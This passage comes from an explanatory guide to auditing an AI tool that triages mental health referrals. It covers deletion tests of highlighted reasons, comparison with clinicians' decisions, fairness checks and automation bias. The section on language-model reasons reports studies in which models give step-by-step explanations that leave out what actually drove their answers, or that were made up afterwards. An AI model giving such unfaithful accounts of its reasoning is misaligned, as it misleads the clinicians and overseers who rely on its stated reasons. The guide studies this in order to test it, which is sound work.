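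A weight can also be faithful to the model but clinically odd. Drug use was the strongest factor against panic treatment, which may reflect whom the service accepted for that treatment more than anything about panic. Readable weights at least let someone notice this and question it. Kelly and colleagues had not yet tested the display with clinicians. The model also needs completed questionnaires, which Leah's GP has not sent. If a language model extracted the answers from a letter, that step would need testing too.

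### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions such as "Why not perinatal?", which makes it the closest method to asking a colleague. But the same ability lets it produce a convincing explanation for a decision it did not make.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, asked language models to find passages in hospital notes that supported particular diagnosis codes. The best model's choices agreed quite well with passages that medical professionals had marked. The model had not assigned the codes, so its passages were plausible evidence for them but could not show how anyone had chosen them. The same limit would apply to a triage tool if a classifier picked the team and a language model then wrote the reasons. The models also sometimes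 failed to copy passages exactly, so the researchers had to write software to match the quotations to the notes. A service should therefore check a tool's quotations before any such software has corrected them.

Evidence suggests that having one model write out its reasoning step by step before recommending a team may not show what drove the recommendation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises the main experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with hints that the models' explanations never mentioned. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justified answers after the fact when given realistic questions without such hints, at rates that varied widely between products. In 2026 Afolabi and colleagues removed single steps from models' reasoning about medical questions. Only about 10% of these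 removals changed the answer, and they improved it about as often as they made it worse.

The 10% figure probably understates how much the reasoning mattered. If two steps both mention a delusion, removing either one may not change the recommendation, even though removing both would. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a referral letter with years of notes. Still, it gives a nurse little reason to assume that each step in a neat written argument contributed to the recommendation.

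Asking the model again does not show whether its stated reasons drove the recommendation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, reports that consistent answers can hide reasoning that differs or that the model made up afterwards. A service could instead use Turpin's method and add "Dr Shah thinks this is one for early intervention" to letters that suit the perinatal team. If the recommendation changes and the explanation mentions only symptoms, the explanation has left out the reason for the change.

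### What a map of patients distorts

The nurse may conclude from the map on the Oxford screen that Leah belongs with early intervention because her cross is among that team's patients. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE, the method behind the map, works well when the groups really are compact and far apart, but also that it can fail badly.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example where a t-SNE map shows two clear clusters although the original points are all almost equally far apart. In another example, two real groups merge into one blob. Another map shows two tidy clusters but misrepresents the outliers that make up a third of the data. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes data whose points are all roughly the same distance apart in different directions. For these data, the best map by t-SNE's own standard can put every point in practically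 the same place.

The outliers matter most for triage, since they may be patients who fit none of the five teams. The classifier also does not use the map, which is only a picture of the model's numbers. A safer display would list the closest past referrals according to all 768 numbers and warn the nurse when even the closest was unusually far away.

### Running the tests on one referral

A fuller version of the buyer's deletion test works for highlighted, quoted or high-scoring passages, whichever method chose them:

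1. Run the full record and note the recommended team's score.
2. Delete the passages that the tool gave as reasons, and run the record again.
3. Run those passages on their own, without the rest of the record.
4. Delete the same amount of other text at random, in pieces of similar length. Repeat this many times and average the scores.
5. Change a detail that should not matter, such as the GP's name, and check that neither the score nor the reasons change much.
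6. Run the unchanged record several times, and again after every update to the model.

Suppose a tool gives early intervention a score of 0.80 on a patient's full record. The score is 0.35 without the highlighted text, 0.74 with only that text, and 0.76 on average after random deletion. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures that use these results:

comprehensiveness = 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45

sufficiency = 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06

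The highlighting passes all three tests. High comprehensiveness means that the score depended heavily on the highlighted text. Despite the name, a *low* sufficiency figure is good, because it means that the highlighted text alone nearly reproduced the score. Deleting other text at random lowered the score by only 0.04, about one-eleventh as much as deleting the highlighted text.

The results can also point in different directions:

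| Without the highlighted text | With only the highlighted text | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls a lot | Score hardly changes | The text drove the score |
| Score hardly changes | Score hardly changes | The text supports the score, but so does other text |
| Score falls a lot | Score falls a lot | The model also needed something the tool did not highlight |
| Score hardly changes | Score falls a lot | The text had little to do with the score |

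The case in the second row will be common in mental health records, where staff often copy the same history from note to note. If three notes describe a patient's delusion and the tool highlights one, deleting only that description will change the recommendation little. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that deletion tests cannot distinguish such repetition from an unfaithful explanation. A tester should therefore delete every mention of the delusion before deciding that the highlighting was wrong.

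The displayed reasons can pass this test without being good reasons. Suppose the highlighted text in the worked example included both a description of the patient's delusion and the heading "EI referral". Deleting only the description lowers the score to 0.77, while deleting only the heading lowers it to 0.41. The heading accounted for nearly all of the effect, and deleting both together would not have shown this. The nurse also needs to know whether the recommendation changed. With a score of 0.35, early intervention could still come first if two other teams scored 0.33 and 0.32.

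A tool could also pass by highlighting half the record, since deleting that much would lower almost any score. To prevent this, testers can repeat the measurements with different amounts of text highlighted. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results. Testers also need to compare the score for the highlighted text alone with the score for a blank page, because if the model gave early intervention 0.70 for a blank page, any passage would look sufficient.

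There is no agreed pass mark, and the result from one referral is weak evidence about a tool. Li and colleagues ran both deletion tests across whole datasets, on models that calculate attention much as the Oxford model does, and measured how far the models' precision fell. Taylor and colleagues left a full evaluation of their model's explanations to later work, so how faithful its highlighting is remains unknown.

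### When deletion makes a strange letter

The most serious objection to these tests is that deleting text can produce a record unlike any the model was trained on. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) explains that the prediction may then change because the text is strange rather than because important evidence is missing. In the worked example, random deletion also left gaps but caused a fall of only 0.04, so broken text alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.45. But random deletion usually leaves most of the symptoms in place. A referral to a mental health team that mentions no symptoms is odd in a different way, and its effect on the model's output may be unpredictable.

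Running the model on only the highlighted text is even more artificial, because a whole record may shrink to one sentence. Taylor and colleagues found that their model did better on longer records, so a low score on this test might be partly due to the text being short.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer test than deleting words, which blanks out part of each word's embedding depending on how important the explanation rated the word. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that such tests are more robust than deletion. Developers can also retrain the model on text with gaps, so that the test inputs resemble its training data, but they are then testing a different model from the one the service uses.

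A service without access to the model's internals can ask a clinician to rewrite the letter instead. In Leah's case, "certain the neighbours are discussing her through the wall" might become "lives in a flat with neighbours on both sides", which removes the possible delusion but still reads naturally. If the score falls about as far as it did after deletion, the earlier fall was probably not caused by the unnatural text that deletion left behind. Rewriting takes time, so a service could reserve it for small teams, whose patients contribute little to average results, and for referrals where the deletion tests had surprising results.

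## Comparing the tool's reasons with the teams' decisions

Suppose the deletion tests confirm that the sentence about Leah's neighbours drove her score for early intervention. The service would then know the tool's reason, but not whether it is a good one. It could compare the tool with what teams decided about past patients, but those decisions are an unreliable standard and the record seldom includes the reasons for them. For a fair comparison, clinicians have to make fresh decisions and write down their reasons before they see the tool's output.

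### What an acceptance records

A team's decision to accept a patient depends partly on what she needs, but also on whether the team has room, where she lives and whom it usually takes. Gallagher, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating referrals to three urban specialist mental health services*, examined a year of referrals to three Dublin teams for homeless people. The teams accepted 35%, 60% and 26% of referrals, though the 60% comes from only 20 referrals. All three existed mainly for people with serious mental illness, but one also took some other patients "where there was capacity". Two excluded people whom services on the south side of the city had previously treated, and the third excluded people from north side services. A model trained on these decisions would partly learn how much room the teams had and which side of the city had treated the patient before.

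One team's decisions can also change from month to month. *Expanding the early intervention offer* describes a London children's mental health team that rejected between 12% and 53% of each month's referrals from September 2019 to September 2020. The pandemic began during that period, so some of the variation may reflect changes in the kind of patients referred.

According to *Mental health practitioners’ experiences and practices in making decisions about onward care*, a review of research in emergency departments, staff worded referral letters to match the thresholds of the services they were writing to. One described trying to "fluff the lines as much as I can" to help patients. A model trained on accepted letters may therefore learn which phrases get patients accepted.

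Of the referrals that the Oxford early intervention team was the first to receive, it passed 47% to a general CMHT and 43% to a crisis team, though the paper's count for the second figure is doubtful. These records don't distinguish sound clinical decisions from arbitrary ones, and Taylor and colleagues had no expert-agreed decisions to compare the recorded ones with.

### How far clinicians agree with one another

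Expert decisions would be a better standard, but experts often disagree. In 2009 Norway's national auditor found that community mental health centres refused between 3% and 79% of referrals. Large differences between the centres' patients might have explained this range, so Holman, Ruud and Grepperud (2012), in *Horizontal equity and mental health care*, gave the same 20 real referrals to 42 clinicians at 16 centres. Each clinician chose between refusal, low priority and high priority, first alone and then with the colleagues who shared the job.

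The centres considered identical referrals, but the share they refused in their joint decisions ranged from 5% to 50%. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone rates each referral the same and about 0 if the ratings have nothing to do with the referral. It was between 0.40 and 0.51 for individuals and between 0.39 and 0.58 for teams, so discussion improved agreement little, if at all. Every centre gave high priority to five of the patients, who had problems such as psychosis or a suicide attempt. Eight other patients each received all three ratings from different centres. They included people with drug problems, several disorders at once or failed earlier treatment.

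About 36% of the variation in individual ratings came from clinicians at the same centre judging particular patients differently (this figure includes random error), while 8% came from centres judging particular patients differently. An audit that relied on one experienced clinician could therefore get quite different results with another clinician from the same centre.

Holman and colleagues studied priority, not the choice of team. In *Agreement and consistency in the triaging of musculoskeletal primary care referrals* (2023), Shorthouse, Griffin and colleagues studied a task closer to routing. They asked 29 physiotherapists at a London NHS trust to send each of five referrals to one of eight clinics, reject it or refer it elsewhere. Everyone used the same written guide. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.385, and senior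 staff did about as well as junior staff. The share who made the same choice as an experienced colleague ranged from 17% for an older adult with knee pain to 83% for a hand injury.

Five referrals is a very small sample, and the physiotherapists could not consult anyone, although their guide tells them to in unclear cases. Shorthouse and colleagues also argue that several clinics could legitimately have taken the patient with knee pain. Low agreement does not always mean that somebody is wrong, so an audit needs a way to record that either of two teams would be suitable.

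Clinicians show similar disagreement about the urgency of psychiatric cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians sorted 112 written cases into four urgency levels, with five to eight clinicians rating each case. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time.

The lowest agreement comes from Swedish primary care. In *Human- Versus Machine Learning–Based Triage Using Digitalized Patient Histories in Primary Care*, Entezarjou, Edstedt Bonamy and colleagues (2020) had five doctors read patients' answers to an online questionnaire and decide who needed an urgent physical examination. The average kappa between doctors was 0.20. Another doctor triaged 50 reports twice, and the kappa between the two attempts was only 0.55. A simple machine-learning model reached a kappa of 0.17 against the panel's majority vote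 and identified 42% of the cases that the majority called urgent. The model did poorly, but even an excellent one could not have agreed closely with all five doctors, because they disagreed so much among themselves.

### Running the audit

A service can compare its tool with its clinicians in five steps:

1. Draw a sample of recent referrals that the tool has never processed, including rejected ones, with extra cases from small teams. End each record at the moment of triage and remove anything that reveals the outcome.
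2. Have two clinicians read each record separately. Each writes down a team, or "none of these", and the passages that decided it. They also say whether they would choose differently if every team had room. If they disagree, a third clinician chooses between their answers, but the service keeps both.
3. Run the tool on the same records and save its recommendations and reasons.
4. Give all the reasons, in one format and without saying where they came from, to someone who matches each to a team's written criteria.
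5. Compare the teams, and then the reasons.

Clinicians have to choose a team before the tool runs, because someone who has already seen its answer, "early intervention", may look for psychosis in Leah's letter. Asking which team they would choose if every team had room separates what a patient needs from what the service can offer that week. If clinicians would send 20 patients elsewhere under those conditions, the service has found a shortage, and it should not train a model to repeat the decisions that shortage caused.

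For Leah, the fourth step might produce this table (the criteria are invented):

| Who gave the reason | Passage | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Certain the neighbours are discussing her | Early intervention: possible first episode of psychosis |
| Clinician | Had a baby seven months ago | Perinatal: within a year of birth |
| Tool | Certain the neighbours are discussing her | Early intervention: possible first episode of psychosis |
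| Tool | Old note from the eating disorder service | None: past contact |

Reasons that match no criterion, such as past contact, lack of room or the referrer's reputation, should have their own codes. There may be many such reasons. *An innovative care model for urgent and emergency care* describes urgent care hubs that kept their criteria broad so that referrers would phone to discuss the patient. Such a service would need to write down its working rules before the audit, or nearly every reason would be coded as "none".

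Clinicians' reasons may be incomplete too. Entezarjou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know what their doctors' decisions were based on. A nurse might write "possible psychosis" when she was persuaded by her trust in the GP. A difference between the tool's reasons and hers does not alone prove the tool wrong. The tool's reasons should also pass the deletion tests before they are compared with a clinician's, because there is little point in including highlighted words that had no effect on the score.

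The work is manageable but can take months. Flew and colleagues audited one section of a Leeds CMHT and counted 28 GP referrals in a month. At that rate, a sample of 200 would take about seven months to collect. A single point of access for a whole county could collect it much faster.

### Who should judge the disagreements

A panel of four could judge the cases where the tool and the clinicians who made the first decisions differ, with one senior clinician from each of the two teams in question and two from elsewhere. The panel would see both proposed teams and both sets of reasons in random order, without knowing which came from the tool. Neither the supplier nor the clinicians who made the first decisions should judge these cases. The team that would have to take the patient should not decide alone, because a full team has a motive to find her unsuitable.

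The panel should also review some cases where the tool and the clinicians agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a small check of this kind. One clinician read 16 answers from an AI model, four from each of four groups, which included answers that two automated judges had marked right and answers they had marked wrong. The clinician saw neither the official answers nor the judges' marks. In one case, both judges classified the model's answer as advising care within 24 to 48 hours, but the clinician found no firm advice in it and thought the patient needed an urgent recommendation. The clinician was also one of the study's authors, which is another reason to use a panel.

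Panel members should vote before they discuss a case, because the Norwegian results give little reason to expect discussion to make the answer more reliable. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* treated a case as having one clear answer if at least 75% of clinicians chose the same triage level, and otherwise usually accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Under the same rule, three votes out of four would decide the team. If the panel splits evenly between two teams, the audit should record that either was acceptable.

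### Measuring agreement on the team

Suppose an invented audit covers 200 referrals, and everyone chooses from three teams. The tool's recommendations are in the rows and the clinicians' decisions in the columns:

| Tool | Clinicians: early intervention | Clinicians: perinatal | Clinicians: eating disorders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early intervention | 75 | 16 | 9 | 100 |
| Perinatal | 8 | 48 | 4 | 60 |
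| Eating disorders | 7 | 6 | 27 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 70 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 75 + 48 + 27 = 150 referrals, or 0.75. Some of this would happen by luck. The tool picks early intervention for half of the patients and the clinicians for 45%, so if their choices were unrelated, both would pick it for 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of all patients. Adding the other teams gives the agreement expected by chance:

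pₑ = 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.37

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the two achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.60

With 200 referrals, the margin of error runs from about 0.51 to 0.70. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", so this result is on the border and the choice of label matters little. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, which compared seven language models with physicians on 39,375 patients, set the threshold for strong agreement on the choice of clinic at 0.80. Few of the clinicians in the studies above would have met that threshold when compared with one another.

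A better comparison for the tool's kappa is the kappa between the two clinicians who first read each record. If theirs is 0.58, the tool agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other, but if it is 0.85, the tool has a lot of room to improve.

Kappa also depends on how evenly patients are spread across teams. Suppose the tool and the clinicians each send 180 of 200 patients to an older adults' team and 20 elsewhere, and agree on 170. Agreement is 85%, but chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only 0.17. Comparing kappas from services with different mixes of patients can therefore mislead.

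The table also shows where the disagreements are, which a single number does not. In the most common one, which happened 16 times, the tool chose early intervention and the clinicians chose perinatal. These are patients like Leah, and the tool's reasons for them are the ones to read first.

### The right team for the wrong reason

The audit can now combine agreement on the team with agreement on the main reason. Suppose the results are:

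| | Same main reason | Different main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same team | 120 | 30 |
| Different team | 20 | 30 |

For the 120 referrals where both team and reason match, a spot check by the panel is enough. The check is still needed because the tool may have learned a poor practice from the same clinicians who are now assessing it.

The 30 referrals where the team matched but the reasons differed need deletion tests and a clinician's opinion. Sometimes both reasons are sound, such as when one is weight loss and the other is a fear of eating. But the tool may have chosen the eating disorders team because an old letter had that team's address at the top. If many of the 30 share a clue like this, the developers need to remove it and retrain the model.

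When the tool's reasons match the clinicians' but the chosen teams differ, the disagreement is about which team should take the patient, rather than what her problem is. For Leah, both sets of reasons might include a possible psychosis after childbirth. Retraining the model is unlikely to resolve this disagreement. The managers of the two teams have to decide who takes such patients and put the decision in writing.

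In the remaining 30 referrals, the tool and the clinicians differed on both the team and the reasons. These go to the panel with the full record, because either side may have missed something. If the tool found a decisive note from six years ago that both clinicians overlooked, the service has learned that its own triage can miss old notes.

If the clinicians' choices are treated as correct, the tool's accuracy here is 75% because it matched 150 of them, whatever its reasons. A tool with good reasons for all 150 matches would get the same score. The difference appears only when the misleading clue disappears, for instance because the trust redesigns its letters. If the tool then got half of those 30 patients wrong, its accuracy would fall to 67.5%, although the patients had not changed. Entezarjou and colleagues found that three types of model with about the same accuracy ranked the importance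 of patients' answers quite differently. The closest pair of rankings had a correlation of only 0.32.

The service has to define what counts as the "same main reason" before anyone sees the results. Broad categories make agreement too easy, since almost every mental health referral mentions risk or low mood. To check whether its categories are too broad, the service can compare the tool's reasons for each patient with the clinicians' reasons for a different patient whom they sent to the same team. If the reasons match nearly as often for different patients as for the same patient, the categories are too broad to show anything.

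### Looking for unfair past practice

The tool and the clinicians can agree on the team and the reason and still treat a group of patients unfairly. To check for this, the service needs to compare patients from different groups whose records contain the same reasons.

Suppose blinded readers find 80 referrals that meet the early intervention team's criteria, 40 from group A and 40 from group B. The team accepted 30 patients from A and 18 from B. The tool, which learned from such decisions, recommends early intervention for 31 and 20. It matches the team's habits closely, so its accuracy looks good. The team's reasons may then show how the gap arose. If it cited drug use when it turned away 12 patients from B and three from A, although the letters mentioned drugs equally often in both groups, someone should ask why drugs counted against one group more than the other. (The health-cost audit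 by Obermeyer and colleagues also worked by checking scores against a separate measure of need.)

Written criteria can themselves be unfair. Idelji-Tehrani, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Ethnicity and equity of access to a tier 4 national tic service*, found that a London clinic for children with tics made 43% of its initial rejections because the child's local mental health service was not involved. The rule applies to every child, but if families from some ethnic minorities find it harder to get into local services, as the researchers suggest, it will exclude more of their children. A check that only matches reasons to criteria would count all of these rejections as correct.

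The same study shows that missing data can badly distort the check. The clinic mostly recorded ethnicity after it had accepted a child, so rejected children often had none on file. Among the 93 children with a recorded ethnicity, the clinic had accepted 57% of White children and 57% of the others, which looks fair. The researchers also asked five people to guess from the name of every referred child whether the child was White. The clinic had accepted 39% of the children whose names seemed White to them and 24% of the rest.

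Idelji-Tehrani and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of unconscious bias, because a gap of that size could have arisen by chance (P = 0.078). That reading is generous, because although the study did not find bias, it was too small to rule it out. Only 34 children were in the smaller group, and the paper's power calculation implies that the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 percentage points or more.

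Larger samples do not solve the problem if ethnicity is missing from many records. In *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, Harwood, Rhead and colleagues (2023) studied 85,800 people referred for talking therapy in south London. Most ethnic minority groups were less likely than White British people to receive an assessment. But 18.5% of records had no ethnicity, and the proportion ranged from 6% in one borough to 34% in another. For people classed as "Other", the odds of an assessment were 1.10 times those of White British people when the researchers left out the incomplete records, but 0.55 times when they filled the gaps using census figures.

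Recorded ethnicity may also be wrong. In *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) compared the NHS records of millions of people in England with their answers in the 2021 census. At least 96% of people the NHS recorded as White British had given the same answer in the census. For the Mixed categories the figure was at most 75%, and for "Other Black" it was at most 19%.

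Errors like these can hide unfairness. Suppose teams accept 60% of patients in group A and 40% in group B, but 30% of the patients recorded as B belong to A. The acceptance rate for B will appear to be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%, so the gap will appear to be 14 points instead of 20.

Patients also reach triage by different routes. Chui, Gazard and colleagues (2020), in *Inequalities in referral pathways for young people accessing secondary mental health services*, studied young people with anxiety or depression in south east London. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, the ratio of referrals from social services or the justice system to referrals from GPs was 5.7 times as high for Black African patients as for White British patients, after adjustment for factors such as gender and level of functioning. A police officer may describe a patient's behaviour where a GP would describe symptoms. Auditors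 should therefore compare groups within each source of referral as well as overall. Otherwise, they may mistake differences in how referrals are written for differences between patients.

The service should ask every patient about ethnicity at referral, whatever the outcome, and report those with no answer as a separate group. It should also repeat the analysis with different assumptions about the missing answers. If the direction of the gap changes, as it did for Harwood and colleagues, the service should report that the direction is unknown. An audit of 200 referrals will rarely include enough patients from a small group, so the service will have to add more patients from that group or combine several audits.

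### Repeating it after a change

When the supplier updates the model, the service can run the new version on the same 200 records, because the clinicians' answers are still valid. It should check which patients moved between the four groups, as well as the totals. If the update corrects ten recommendations and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy will stay at 75%, but the ten new mistakes may all concern the perinatal team. The service should add perhaps 50 new referrals each time and never give the supplier the old ones, since a developer could tune the model to them.

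A change in a team's criteria is harder to handle because it makes some of the clinicians' answers out of date. Suppose the perinatal team starts to accept women until two years after a birth instead of one. Clinicians then need to reconsider every referral in the sample that mentions a birth between one and two years earlier, and there may be only four. If the tool keeps sending all four elsewhere, as it was trained to, agreement will fall from 75% to 73% at most, a drop nobody would notice. The service has to examine those four cases separately and add new or invented ones to test the rule properly.

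Teams also change their habits without rewriting anything. *‘No Dumping!’ Threshold Work in Voluntary Sector Mental Healthcare in Inner‐City London* describes traditionally open-door services that began to pay more attention to thresholds as referrals increased. A service should therefore repeat the audit on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, even if no one has announced a change. Each time, it can mix 20 old referrals in with the new ones for the same clinicians to triage again. If they now choose different teams for many of these patients, a fall in the tool's agreement may be due more to the clinicians than to the tool.

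## What clinicians do when they are shown reasons

In an audit, clinicians choose a team before they see the tool's answer, but in daily use Leah's nurse will have the answer on her screen. Suppose the tool recommends early intervention and highlights the sentence about the neighbours. The highlighting should make the nurse more willing to accept the recommendation if it is right, and help her notice if the perinatal team would suit Leah better. If showing reasons only makes clinicians more willing to accept recommendations, it makes the tool more persuasive whether or not the tool is right.

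### Two acceptance rates

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. Leah's nurse would make an error of commission if she sent Leah to early intervention on the tool's advice, even though the letter gave her good reasons to choose the perinatal team. She would make an error of omission if she overlooked a suicide risk because the tool had not flagged one.

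Following a tool's advice is often sensible. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term "cognitive deference" for giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. It adds that whether this is appropriate depends on how good the recommendation is and on the grounds for accepting it. A test of explanations therefore has to measure separately how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

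Suppose that nurses accept 80% of a tool's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones when they see no reasons, and 95% and 80% when they see reasons. Suppose also that nurses who refuse a wrong recommendation always find the right team, and that those who refuse a right one always pick a wrong team. The table shows how many patients out of 100 end up with the right team.

| Tool's own accuracy | Without reasons | With reasons |
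|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 right | 64 + 12 = 76 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| 60 of 100 right | 48 + 24 = 72 | 57 + 8 = 65 |

Showing the same reasons helps when the tool is fairly accurate and does harm when it is less accurate. Both rows can apply to the same tool, because one that is right about 80% of all patients may be right about only 60% of women who have recently given birth. Asking the nurses how much they trust the tool would not reveal this difference, because they accept more of its advice in both rows and their trust would probably rise in both.

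### Higher trust, same decisions

An experiment in Vienna shows how poorly doctors' trust in an AI system can match their behaviour. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 hospital doctors to imagine a shortage of intensive care beds. Within four hours, each doctor read the paper records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each patient's chance of survival. The doctor then saw an estimate from one of two AI systems, looked at the record again and gave a final estimate.

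Both systems gave the same prepared estimate for a given patient. The only difference was that one also displayed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate most. Some of those factors were real and others were invented, and the researchers had generated their values at random.

To measure how much the advice counted, Laxar and colleagues used a figure called weight on advice:

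weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A doctor who starts at 60%, sees advice of 30% and finishes at 50% has moved 10 points out of a possible 30, which gives a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Overall, the doctors' estimates moved a median of 4 percentage points towards the advice. In 30% of cases the estimates did not move, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice.

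Months later, the researchers asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with the chart a median rating of 7 out of 10 and the other a median of 4. So a chart of random values much improved the doctors' opinion of the system but had no detectable effect on their estimates. The trust ratings had some value, since doctors who reported more trust in the software also tended to move further towards its advice. But they would have been a poor guide to which system influenced doctors more.

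The experiment has limits as evidence about triage. Laxar and colleagues designed it to detect a difference in weight of 0.2, so it could have missed a smaller one. Some doctors questioned the factors in the chart, which may have cancelled out the chart's persuasive effect. The experiment did not measure whether the advice made estimates more accurate. Doctors can also move an estimate partway towards the advice, which Leah's nurse cannot do when choosing a team.

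### When the advice is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues ran the best-known test of explanations for bad advice, also in 2023. As The Hospitalist reported, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In two cases they had no AI advice, which gave a baseline. In six they saw an AI's prediction, and in half of those the researchers had deliberately biased it. A random half of the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the chest x-ray the AI had used. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition:

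| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with images | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with images | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The images recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, too little to rule out chance. Yet they contained the clue clinicians needed. The images showed the AI responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Leah's nurse might do better if a tool highlighted "EI referral" in a letter's heading, because a bad reason may be easier to recognise in words than in a shaded x-ray. Jabbour and colleagues did not test text explanations.

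Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A triage tool that performs well during a demonstration could likewise lead staff to accept its later mistakes.

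Both experiments predate the wide use of language models, which give their reasons in fluent sentences. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the rest after statistical adjustment. Because every doctor had access to AI advice, part of the gap may be due to one group missing out on good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough.

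Expertise made a great difference in the largest recent experiment. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. Xu told Columbia University for *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that explanations written by a language model raised the public's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. A nurse at a single point of access may be an expert on psychosis but much closer to a student on eating disorders, so the same display could help her with one referral and mislead her with another.

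### When reasons helped

Some studies report better decisions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave them the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

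Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists accepted more of GPT-4's correct diagnoses when they saw its step-by-step reasoning, but no more of its wrong ones. When GPT-4 was right, the reasoning raised acceptance from between 81% and 90% to between 91% and 94%. When it was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed it 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a bare diagnosis. The reasoning was therefore useful, but these figures don't show that it helps doctors catch the model's mistakes, as Spitzer and colleagues concluded.

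Some of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. In cases where whether GPT-4 was right did not depend on the format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have identified the best one.

Results from other kinds of imaging are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone. A similar earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found only a slight gain in accuracy, which was larger for more experienced clinicians. The 2024 experiment found no link between the gain and experience.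 *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an image showing what the AI had relied on raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

A study can also look encouraging because it never tested bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI was right, as acknowledged in its discussion, so an explanation that persuaded clinicians to accept any advice, right or wrong, would have done very well.

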